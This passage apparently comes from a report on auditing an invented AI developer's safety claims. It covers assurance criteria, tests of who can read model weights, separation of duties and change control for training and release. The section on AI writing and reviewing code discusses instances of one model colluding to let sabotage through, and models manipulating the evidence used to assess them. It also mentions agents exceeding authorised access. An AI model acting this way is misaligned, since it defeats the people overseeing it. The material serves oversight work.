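The international version is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the IAASB, whose auditing standards are used in many countries outside the United States. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability is close to measurability in the American version, and neutrality is close to objectivity, so the main addition is that the intended readers must be able to understand the result. Relevance also depends on those readers, because relevant criteria produce information that helps them make decisions.

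More than one set of criteria can be suitable. In the PCAOB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Developers can likewise measure "safe" in different ways, provided that each says which measure it chose. Both standards require the criteria to be available to readers of the report.

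If criteria are too vague for competent people to agree on the answer in a full examination, both standards also rule them out for a limited-assurance review, which offers less confidence. Under the international standard, an auditor who can't get suitable criteria must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report still can't say that the auditor followed the standard.

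ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests a check for criteria drawn from laws and regulations, and it works just as well on a safety claim. The auditor asks whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. If they could, the rule is too vague, and managers should write a "basis of preparation" that explains how they applied it to their company. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the rule and the explanation.

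### Rewriting Marlstone's claims

#### Custody

The custody claim is less precise than its number makes it sound. Suppose the 40 are 25 people and 15 services, and one of the services runs any code that Marlstone's 300 engineers submit. Any of those engineers could then write a job that copies the weights. The count of 40 leaves them out, so the claim would fail on completeness. "Final weights" is also vague, since it may or may not include backups and the compressed copy used to answer customers.

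A testable version would read, "At noon UTC on 1 October 2026, 40 accounts could read the files of the released checkpoint or any copy of it. The count includes every account whose holder could obtain this permission, or run code that has it, without another person's approval." With this wording, Marlstone would have to restrict the service or publish a count of at least 300, even before the auditor tests anything.

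The new version does well on measurability and objectivity, because two auditors should arrive at the same count whatever they think of the company. It is weaker on relevance, because a customer worried about theft would care about the whole year, and a count at noon on one day doesn't cover even the day before. The criteria also don't determine whether 40 is few enough.

#### Process

In the process claim, "code" has to include configuration files, data filters and graders, since all of them affect what the model learns. The phrase "in the release" needs a starting date. "Reviewed" is the hardest word to define, because two auditors would agree on whether the system recorded an approval but might well disagree on whether someone who approved 800 lines in 90 seconds had reviewed them.

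Authorship has also become harder to define. If an engineer asks an AI model to write a change and then approves it, the history may show a separate author and approver even though only one person was involved. The rewritten claim could be: "Between the previous release and 1 October 2026, a person approved the final version of every change to the listed repositories before it took effect. That person had neither written the change nor told an AI tool to write it."

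This claim can be measured, but the test covers recorded approval rather than careful reading. An auditor can also check all the changes with a database query, which is better than a sample for a claim about "every" change. If Marlstone let seven emergency fixes through without approval, it should list them as exceptions. Readers would learn more from a claim that lists its exceptions than from a claim about "every" change that the auditor then finds to be false.

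#### Measurement

Say Marlstone's test has 200 questions about laboratory work, the threshold is 50%, and Quarry scored 30%. That could still mean two very different things. If Quarry has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is

$$1 - (1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

The same model therefore scores about 30%, below the threshold, if the test counts only first answers, and about 83%, far above it, if the test counts the best of five. The gap would usually be smaller with real questions, since some are easy for the model and others nearly impossible, but the claim still fails ICAEW's check.

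Marlstone has to specify the checkpoint, whether the safeguards were on, the edition of the questions, the number of attempts, any tools or special prompting, and how it marked the answers. The claim might become: "On the 200 questions in edition 3 of Marlstone's laboratory test, the released checkpoint, with its safeguards off and no tools, answered 30% correctly at the first attempt. The release committee had set the threshold at 50% on 1 June 2026." An annex would hold the prompts and the marking rules.

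Reliability is now good, but neutrality and relevance are still in doubt. Marlstone chose both the questions and the threshold. If nobody has shown that a model scoring below 50% is less dangerous than one scoring above it, the auditor can confirm the score, but the reader still won't know how to use it. To test completeness, the auditor would need a biologist to judge whether the questions leave out something important.

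#### Behaviour

Nearly every word of the behaviour claim is open to interpretation. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a "novice" could be a chemistry student or whether help that saves a week is "material". PCAOB allows auditors to report on future performance, and accepts a wider range of reasonable estimates there than for hard data. But it tells them not to accept an engagement whose criteria are too subjective for reasonably consistent measurement. IAASB likewise excludes vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. The claim fails on measurability as it stands, because two specialists could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether Quarry's help was material.

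Marlstone could replace the original claim with an experimental result: "In a trial with 100 adults who had no laboratory training, the half who used Quarry completed at most 5 percentage points more of a set of harmless laboratory tasks than the half who used only a search engine." An auditor could test that, but it is a measurement claim about 100 people and one set of tasks, while the original was about anyone who might ever use the model.

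The IAASB lets auditors give assurance on one aspect of a subject when only that aspect has suitable criteria, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. It also rules out tailor-made criteria that produce a misleading report. If Marlstone printed its original sentence as a headline and put the auditor's opinion on the trial underneath, many readers would think the auditor had confirmed the headline. The opinion must exclude the original claim. Marlstone's good process scores don't change this, because the process doesn't determine what a model learns.

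Partial assurance is common in other fields. The Journal of Accountancy cites an analysis in which 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023 had outside assurance on at least part of it. The danger is that a company could choose the part that makes it look best. The IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has left out more significant matters with worse results. For example, Marlstone might offer its biology trial for audit and not mention a bad result on cyberattacks.

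### A sentence from a system card

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Suppose Quarry's card (invented, like the company) contains this sentence: "After extensive testing, our experts concluded that Quarry does not significantly increase biological risk."

It mixes a process claim (the testing) with a behaviour claim (the risk), and puts an opinion between them. An auditor could offer Marlstone the following version:

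"Between 3 and 28 August 2026, six named specialists ran the tests in Annex A on the released checkpoint. Before the release committee voted on 25 September, all six signed a memo saying that, in their view, Quarry does not significantly increase biological risk. The memo lists every test run, including those that staff discarded."

The new version drops "extensive" and lets readers judge from the annex. It also replaces the statement about risk with one about what six people concluded. That is a historical fact an auditor can check, though checking it doesn't confirm that the six were right. If two of them refused to sign, the new version would be false, while the original could still pass as true because some experts did reach that conclusion.

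### Criteria that already exist

Borrowing existing criteria would save Marlstone a great deal of work. In a joint 2025 report on AI assurance, AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Several bodies now publish material that an auditor could use at least in part, though it covers custody much better than behaviour.

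#### The Trust Services Criteria

The Trust Services Criteria behind SOC 2 reports are the easiest to defend, because the PCAOB treats criteria as suitable by definition if they come from a body the AICPA has designated to issue them. The Trust Services Criteria fit Marlstone's custody claim well and its process claim fairly well, since both claims concern access and change management.

But the criteria don't specify how many people may read a set of weights. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023), which compares the criteria with a catalogue of cloud-security controls, describes them as outcome-based. The auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting objectives set by the company's own managers. If Marlstone's objective is to protect customers' conversations, the company could meet the criteria without mentioning the weights. Zeltser, a chief information security officer, adds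 that the audited company also decides which systems the report covers and how its controls address each criterion.

They also don't cover the measurement and behaviour claims. The category that sounds closest, processing integrity, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which a model can do while still returning instructions for a weapon.

AICPA is revising these criteria. Its SOC 2 Working Group published a draft in late October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November, AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes the audited system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For now, an auditor of Quarry's October release would use the existing editions.

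#### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI-management standard, could support a claim that Marlstone has a process for assessing risk. ICAEW says that ISO/IEC 27001, the older, related standard for information security, is not suitable for assurance by itself, and that a company should first convert it into control objectives specific to its own operations. The same should apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because an auditor can't determine from a requirement to manage risk whether a score of 30% should block a release.

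To make its safety claim testable, Marlstone could take specific controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which extends the alliance's earlier catalogue of cloud-security controls to AI systems. The matrix describes controls that ought to exist, but Marlstone and its auditor would still have to agree on the numbers, such as how quickly someone who leaves the company must lose access to the weights. Checking that every control is in place also would not measure Quarry's behaviour.

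#### COSO's guidance

COSO (2026) says its February guidance on generative AI, by Emett and colleagues, is for people who deploy and oversee AI in an organisation, including internal and external auditors. The guidance sorts uses of AI into eight types, such as posting entries and monitoring, and gives minimum controls and sample metrics for each. These controls and metrics are closer to testable criteria than COSO's general framework, which ICAEW also considers unsuitable for assurance on its own.

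The guidance's main limitation for Marlstone is that it is written for companies that use models, so it would help Marlstone's finance department more than the team that trains Quarry. A company that uses a model to reconcile invoices can check the output against the invoices, but a developer has no comparable record to check against during pretraining. The guidance also doesn't cover traditional IT general controls, beyond advising companies to apply them to models, so it adds little to the custody and process claims.

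#### A standard that tests behaviour

One newer standard, AIUC-1, does involve tests of behaviour. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures them. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence. According to Bramwell (2026), AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

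This division of labour resembles the joint team that Marlstone would need. It also relies heavily on one company, which wrote the standard and sells both the certificate and the insurance. Paying for failures gives the company a reason to test honestly, but earning money from certificates gives it some reason to be lenient, and it is hard to predict which incentive will be stronger. The standard is also meant for businesses that build or buy agents. If Quarry refused thousands of harmful requests, that would be useful evidence about those requests, but it would not settle the claim about novices and biological weapons.

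### The developer's own framework

The remaining benchmark is Marlstone's own safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and the results that would stop a release. Only this benchmark contains Marlstone's biological-risk threshold, so the auditor needs it to test the measurement claim. The Illinois Act also relies on such frameworks. Both sets of attestation standards allow criteria that the company wrote itself, but they more readily accept criteria from expert bodies that consult the public. The PCAOB expects the auditor to test company-written criteria against all four attributes.

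A developer can change the thresholds in its own framework. Suppose the next model, Quarry 2, scores 55% on the laboratory test, above the threshold of 50%. On 10 March the release committee raises the threshold to 60%, and on 12 March it releases the model. An auditor who uses the framework in force on release day will correctly find that Quarry 2 scored below the threshold, even though the threshold did not constrain the release.

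A ban on changes would be a poor solution. Marlstone might discover that the test questions had leaked into Quarry 2's training data, which would make the score meaningless, or that the original threshold rested on a mistake. A company that couldn't then revise its framework would be stuck with a bad test. It is better to treat the framework like any other controlled document:

- The auditor fixes the edition that applies before the tests start.
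- Someone outside the team that wants to release the model approves any change.
- The audit report lists each change during the period, with the reason for it.
- If a change came after the results, the report also gives the outcome under the old edition.

With these rules, Marlstone could still raise its threshold on 10 March, but readers would learn that Quarry 2 had failed the earlier one. The rules don't help if the framework was weak to begin with, since a threshold of 95% would be useless even if it never changed.

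### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

Even with established criteria, the quality of an audit depends on the auditor. Members of AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warn in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that the market for SOC 2 reports is putting pressure on their quality. The February 2026 article appeared in AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, and is not a formal ruling.

The concern is with the dozens of competing companies that now sell software for preparing SOC reports, some of which promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. The software can be useful because it collects evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves the client from sending screenshots. But most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some refer their clients to networks of small firms that can. The marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands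 of reports a year.

Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, says the vendors are trying to dictate how an examination works without understanding the professional standards. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says any five of the cheap reports from the same source are identical except for the client's logo. Journal of Accountancy also notes that a rushed report may rely too heavily on asking the client questions.

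These critics have a commercial interest because they work for firms that sell slower and more expensive examinations. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The article does not count defective reports, and it is hard to say how common they are.

AICPA is acting on the problem through peer review, in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan to identify reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early, starting on 1 June 2026. Possible consequences for a firm include changes to its quality system or an outside review of its finished engagements. Zeltser says he isn't aware of any firm that has faced discipline for a lax examination.

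A template is especially unhelpful for an AI developer. The standard list of controls covers things every software company has, such as laptops and former employees' accounts, and Marlstone could pass an audit of those controls while 300 engineers were able to copy Quarry's weights. Linton advises readers to ask whether the controls reflect the industry's risks and whether the tests suit the controls. A reader of Marlstone's report could start by searching the system description for where the company stores its weights, and then check whether the auditor tried to read them or only asked who could.

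## Testing access to model weights and the separation of duties

Marlstone's custody claim is the easiest of its four to test, because the auditor can check it in the company's own systems. Marlstone has restricted the service that would have let 300 engineers copy the weights. It now claims that 40 accounts could read Quarry's released checkpoint, or any copy of it, at noon UTC on 1 October 2026. The auditor finds every copy of the weights, lists every account that could read one, and compares that list with the 40 accounts Marlstone approved. The auditor also tests how accounts gain and lose access over the year.

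### Finding every copy

The most detailed public guidance on protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, however good the security is elsewhere. For Quarry, the auditor would look in at least these places:

- the main checkpoint store, including late checkpoints that are nearly as capable as the released one
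- the shared disks of research clusters, which are groups of computers on which researchers run experiments
- evaluation servers, including any that Marlstone set up for outside assessors
- the servers that answer customers, some of which may belong to a cloud company
- backups and compressed copies
- researchers' own computers.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though this is probably becoming rarer.

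Auditors can start with Marlstone's register of checkpoints, but it won't show copies that nobody registered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check an inventory of models against training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. A training job that saved a model missing from the register would be worth investigating.

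The auditor can also search for very large files. If Quarry has 500 billion weights and each takes 16 bits, a full copy occupies 1 terabyte (TB). RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, and a 4-bit copy would occupy only 250 gigabytes (GB). A search for files near 1 TB or for the original's hash would miss it. Engineers also tend to split weights across many files, so the auditor should add up the sizes within each folder.

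### Listing who can read them

To find out who has access, the auditor should query the storage systems, cloud accounts, clusters and the system that holds the encryption keys, or watch an administrator run the queries. The auditor shouldn't start from Marlstone's approved list, because that list is part of what the test is checking. If the permissions name a group, the auditor lists its members, including members of any groups inside it. On a research cluster, a group called "research" might include people who joined two years ago for a different project.

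Some accounts have no permission to read the weights but can easily get it. A cloud administrator can often grant that permission to any account, including their own. RAND considers editing the code that can access the weights, or the settings that protect them, just as sensitive as reading the weights. Marlstone's claim rightly counts everyone who could obtain access without another person's approval, but it should also specify whether the count includes the cloud company's staff.

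Contractors are easy to miss because they may not appear in the personnel system. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Reaching the model is different from copying its weights, but an auditor would want to trace the same path.

Service accounts belong to programs, not employees, so auditors can't find unneeded ones by comparing accounts with the list of former employees. Anyone who can edit a program or has its password effectively has its access too.

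AI agents combine several of these difficulties. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised access on several occasions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the example of a developer whose coding agents can reach some internal systems and whose deployed model may gain more access over time. For each agent, the auditor needs to know who owns it, who can give it tasks and whose credentials it uses. If it borrows an engineer's credentials, the log will record the agent's actions under the engineer's name. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that internal models can help a malicious insider do more damage.

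### Forty approved, 57 found

Suppose the auditor's list has 57 entries. All 40 approved accounts are on it, along with 17 others. The auditor investigates each of the 17.

| Entries | What the auditor finds | Does it add to the count? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Approved accounts that appear a second time under a different name | No |
| 3 | Accounts that can open an encrypted backup but can't use its key | No |
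| 2 | Accounts that Marlstone created on 2 October | No |
| 4 | Cloud administrators who can give themselves permission | Yes |
| 1 | A contractor whose work ended in August | Yes |
| 1 | An evaluation service that loads a compressed copy | Yes |
| 1 | A coding agent that inherited an engineer's permissions | Yes |

The auditor must verify each of Marlstone's explanations independently. The auditor matches the five duplicates by their internal identification numbers, checks who could use the backup key on 1 October, and looks up the creation dates of the two new accounts in the log. If nobody can say who owns an account, the auditor still counts it.

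Excluding ten entries leaves seven, so 47 accounts could read the weights and the claim of 40 is false. Because the claim gives an exact number, even one extra account would have made it false. It would be reassuring if none of the seven had ever opened the files, but the claim is about who could read them. If Marlstone produced a memo approving the four administrators, it would support a claim that only approved accounts have access, but it wouldn't change the count.

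The coding agent adds only one to the count because it takes tasks from three engineers who are already on the list. If any of the 300 engineers could give it tasks, the count would be above 300 again.

Marlstone can correct its claim to 47, and the auditor can examine the corrected claim. The contractor's account is still a deviation, because someone should have closed it in August. The auditor would next check every other contractor who left during the year. If Marlstone hadn't kept a history of permission changes, nobody could reconstruct who had access at noon on 1 October, and the auditor couldn't confirm 40, 47 or any other number.

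### How accounts gain and lose access

Many security teams now avoid giving anyone permanent access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a process in which employees must ask a coworker for time-limited access to critical systems and give a business reason. At the third of its five security levels, RAND also recommends that no one have permanent access.

Requiring a second person to approve temporary access to the weights is a good control, but it makes a headcount harder to interpret. Suppose 200 Marlstone engineers may each request an hour with the weights. They are not among the 47 people counted as having access, because someone else has to approve each request. If the approvers agree to everything within ten seconds, 47 gives a poor idea of how many people can reach the weights. The auditor should therefore also publish the number of people who may request access. For a sample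 of requests, the auditor checks that someone other than the requester approved each one, that the reason made sense and that the access ended on time. The sampling formula given earlier sets the limit on what a clean sample can show. Counting refusals is also useful.

To test whether access is removed when it should be, auditors usually start with employees who have left. They should also check contractors and people who changed jobs. For service accounts, the equivalent is to look for programs that no longer run.

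Companies also ask managers to review permissions periodically, but a manager can easily confirm 500 permissions without checking them. With Marlstone's consent, the auditor could give a test account an unnecessary permission to a dummy file just before a review and see whether the manager removes the permission.

RAND expects even a basic system to log which account accessed the weights and when. At its second level, staff can add entries to the log but can't edit them. An auditor can test this directly:

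1. An authorised employee opens a weights file at an agreed time, and the auditor looks for the entry.
2. The auditor tries to open the file from an account that should fail, and checks whether the security team notices.
3. A log administrator tries to delete both entries.

The auditor has to repeat the test at each place that holds a copy of the weights, because the main store's log won't record someone reading a file from a cluster's disk.

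### What a clean access test leaves open

Any authorised person could still steal the weights even if the auditor had found exactly 40 accounts and no deviations. RAND's main remedy is to limit what authorised people can do. At RAND's third level, they work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. In one version, researchers can run any code alongside the weights, but the system limits how much data they can take out.

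RAND gives the example of a monthly allowance of 1 GB per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need almost 21 years to remove a 250 GB compressed copy of Quarry, but all 50 together would need five months. They could remove 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, although RAND elsewhere suggests keeping the total below 1% a year. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the auditor needs to test the limit on combined output as well as the limit for each researcher.

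The test also can't rule out an unknown copy, such as one on a disk that someone disconnected before the search. It doesn't cover attackers who don't need an account because they exploit a software flaw or steal a server. A list of permissions addresses only some of the ways to attack. RAND identified 38 distinct ones, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

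A developer's know-how is even harder to track, because counting accounts can't capture every way it can be shared. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that techniques for building better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

The security levels that developers now cite, SL1 to SL5, come from RAND's 2024 report. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

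| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant staff only, with a log |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, and regular searches for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that hinders copying, and two-person approval of changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on output |
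| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. At SL3, it would let up to 100 people run code with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 copy the weights. Marlstone's original 40 accounts belonged to 25 people and 15 services. If all 25 people could copy the weights, Marlstone exceeded RAND's limit of 20.

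RAND's experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND stresses that its levels are a rough guide and not a standard, so an auditor shouldn't accept "we meet SL3" as a claim until the developer has turned it into specific controls.

Developers have used the levels rather loosely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can, for example, replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that SL4 is now an industry-wide recommendation, but that Anthropic isn't lowering any of its existing protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety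 Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer that promises measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluation gave the developer no credit for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none.

Readers also need to check which insiders a promise covers. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data, and Anthropic describes them as protection against non-state attackers. But *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier policy that put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope for ASL-3, which it defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. That exclusion would apply to everyone on Marlstone's access list.

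The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3, but outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic, for example, has published its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* only in redacted form, partly to limit what attackers can learn about its current protections. An auditor could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and test the controls in it.

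Hardware might eventually make some controls on access to weights easier to verify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes devices that physically enforce who has custody of the weights, which would let a developer make commitments about access that others could check. An auditor would then spend less time reviewing permission lists and more time checking whether every copy of the weights is inside such a device.

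### Duties that one person shouldn't combine

Even when few people can access the weights, an authorised person can still misuse several permissions together. The auditor can use the same system records that provide the access list to see who can perform each step of training and release. The table below covers the combinations of permissions that matter most for safety claims.

| Duty | Keep it separate from | What one person could otherwise do | Compensating control |
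|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Approving the same code | Add a harmful change that nobody else reads | Later review by someone outside the team |
| Setting rewards | Running the final evaluations | Train the model towards the test questions, so that its score looks safer than it is | A second team runs questions the first has never seen |
| Running evaluations | Setting thresholds | Repeat a test until a run passes, or adjust the threshold to fit the score | A dated copy of the threshold and a record of every run |
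| Setting thresholds | Approving release | Relax a limit to meet a launch date | The board sees the result under the old threshold too |
| Approving release | Building or evaluating the model | Approve their own work | A reviewer from another project must agree |
| Administering logs | Every activity in the logs | Copy the weights and delete the evidence | An immediate second copy of the log under someone else's control |

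The auditor tests the table by looking for people who hold both permissions in a pair, then checking whether they used both on the same model. Suppose nine people at Marlstone can edit Quarry's graders and also run its final evaluations, and two of them did both. Giving nine people both permissions is a weakness in the design of the control. It is more serious that two of them used both, because they could have influenced the score Marlstone published. The auditor would ask another team to repeat those evaluations.

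Strict separation of duties is difficult in research. A researcher may have an idea in the morning, change a reward, train a small model and test it by evening. If three other people had to take part, most such experiments would never happen. Restricting access to the weights is difficult for a similar reason, since RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need to read all the weights. Its experts argued most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

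A sensible compromise is to let researchers combine duties on experimental models and to require separation once a model becomes a candidate for release. This works only if experimental code and rewards can't enter the release candidate without a fresh review. Weights need tighter control at both stages, because unreleased models are also worth stealing.

RAND also suggests that staff should have no way around two-person approval, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. At SL4, it would add a delay of at least 24 hours to changes in the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have a chance to see and block them. An attacker who takes over two employees' accounts at night then can't both propose and approve a change before morning.

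### When AI writes the code and reviews it

The table assumes a person carries out each duty. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show who reviewed that code. If one instance (a running copy) of a model rewrites one of Quarry's graders at Marlstone and another instance of the same model approves the change, it isn't obvious whether this counts as a review by someone else.

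There is a reasonable case that it does. The second instance hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, and Marlstone can tell it to look for reasons to reject the change. The second instance can also run tests that the author skipped. Auditors treat two human colleagues as separate people even though they may have had the same teachers and share the same bad habits. Marlstone can measure how well the arrangement works by planting 100 known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds.

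The argument against treating two instances of the same model as a separate author and reviewer is that they have the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots. Suppose each overlooks 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but this rises to 10% if they overlook exactly the same faults.

Deliberate harm is a bigger problem when one instance of a model reviews another's work. Separating duties discourages fraud because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, who might refuse or report the attempt. But if training has given the model a harmful goal, both instances have that goal, and the second may approve the first one's sabotage without any persuasion. Testing the reviewer with planted faults wouldn't reveal this, since it could report every planted fault and still let the first instance's sabotage through.

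A second instance of the same model is a useful automated check for ordinary bugs, and the auditor can credit it according to its measured results. But for the separation of duties, the auditor should treat all instances of one model as a single party. A model from a different developer would probably be more independent, though the two models may have learned from much of the same data.

Marlstone's process claim already requires a person to approve every change, but the volume of AI-written code could make that approval meaningless. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 200 changes a day would need almost 17 hours. A more realistic process would have people carefully read every change to graders, evaluations, access rules and logs, and let AI review most of the rest, with people checking a sample. Marlstone would then have to narrow its claim that a person approves every change.

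Separation of duties is also difficult in monitoring. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also recommends code review to limit AI models' opportunities for sabotage, but does not specify whether a person must do it. Anthropic acknowledges that more capable systems might manipulate the evidence people use to assess them. An auditor would want to know whether Claude is checking Claude, and whether people read a sample of the logs themselves.

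### An internal audit team

Permissions can change the day after an outside auditor leaves. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that developers set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies do. Such a team examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on the largest risks for the board to approve.

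Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. At Marlstone, a model-level audit would examine whether the biology test properly measures dangerous ability. A system-level audit would cover access to the weights, logs and incident response. A governance-level audit would check whether the release committee has real power to refuse a release.

They argue that a company needs all three. Model-level findings go out of date fastest and do nothing to prevent theft. System-level audits can't establish how dangerous the model is, and governance can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail. Their example is the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

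Staffing the audit involves a trade-off between independence and security. Employees know the systems and can work without sending secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt a company's audit of itself. An engineer who recently designed a control also shouldn't audit it. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may not understand how the teams work. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This seems right for Marlstone, provided that the board, not the head of research, decides whether to keep the chief audit executive.

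The team must also decide how often to repeat its tests. Annual audits are the usual baseline for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. For technical controls where audit findings go out of date quickly, they suggest continuous automated checks. Marlstone could compare its permissions with its approved list every night, which would have found the contractor's account in August. Someone would have to monitor the check itself, because anyone able to edit it could hide an account.

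Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to information, which is risky when the information includes model weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access the task requires, and using isolated rooms for the most sensitive material. Auditors can run the access test using the permissions and logs, without seeing the weights themselves. If they were given permission to read the weights, Marlstone would have to add them to its count of people with that access.

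Gomez and colleagues base the proposal on experience in other industries and don't test it at an AI developer. Because internal auditors work for the company, customers and regulators would still need an outside auditor. That auditor could use the nightly comparisons to decide where to look, but would have to repeat enough of them to know that they work.

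## Testing changes to training, models and releases

Only 47 accounts can read Quarry's weights, but many more people at Marlstone can change what the model does. Marlstone's process claim is that someone other than the author approved every change to the listed repositories. The auditor can test most of this claim from the change history. But some important changes to the model's behavior happen outside those repositories, so the auditor first has to find out what they are.

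### What counts as a change

Quarry's behaviour depends on its code, its training data, how graders scored its attempts, which checkpoint Marlstone released and the software around the model. Someone could change Quarry's answers without touching any code, for example by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

A tiny edit can have a large effect. Suppose Marlstone's safety classifier gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, it blocks 970. After customers complain about false alarms, an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8. The classifier now blocks only 820, so 180 harmful requests get through instead of 30.

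The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for a documented baseline, meaning the approved version of everything the model depends on. Its list includes compressed copies of the weights and the pass marks for evaluations. It also expects to see test results compared with the previous version, but largely leaves developers to decide which tests a given change requires. COSO's guidance, by Emett and colleagues, calls for a fresh risk assessment before any significant change takes effect, including changes that a supplier makes. Marlstone might adopt rules like these:

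| What changes | Record the auditor would expect | When to repeat evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | List of files with hashes, share of each source, version of the filters, approver | Full tests on the resulting model, since nobody can predict from the list what it will learn |
| Reward function or grader | Old and new versions, the reason, a set of attempts scored under both, approver | Full tests on the resulting model, however small the edit |
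| Training settings | Configuration file, plus a log of anything staff changed during the run | Full tests on the resulting model, and a comparison with an earlier checkpoint if staff changed a setting midway |
| Checkpoint choice | The candidates, their scores and the reason for the choice | Full tests, unless this exact checkpoint has already had them |
| System prompt | Full text of every version, the time it went live, approver | A short set of behaviour and refusal tests for every edit, and more for instructions on sensitive subjects |
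| Safety classifier or threshold | Version, threshold, missed requests and false alarms before and after | Safeguard tests every time |
| Serving software | Version, hardware, compression method, comparison with the old outputs | The same fixed prompts every time, and safety tests if the answers differ by more than a set margin |

Marlstone can let changes accumulate, freeze a candidate and test everything together instead of running the full tests after every edit. The auditor checks the freeze by comparing the date of the tests with the date of the last change. Quarry's specialists finished testing on 28 August. If someone rewrote the system prompt on 20 September, the specialists tested a different product from the one customers got, and Marlstone needs to show that it repeated the tests its rules require.

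Rules of this kind also give staff an incentive to call a change minor. The auditor can ask a technical specialist to reclassify a sample of "minor" changes without seeing the original label.

### Tracing one release backwards

To trace Quarry, the auditor starts from a server that answers customers and works back:

1. An administrator computes the hash of the weights on the server while the auditor watches. Marlstone serves a compressed copy, so the auditor finds the compression job that produced this hash and reads off the hash of the original checkpoint.
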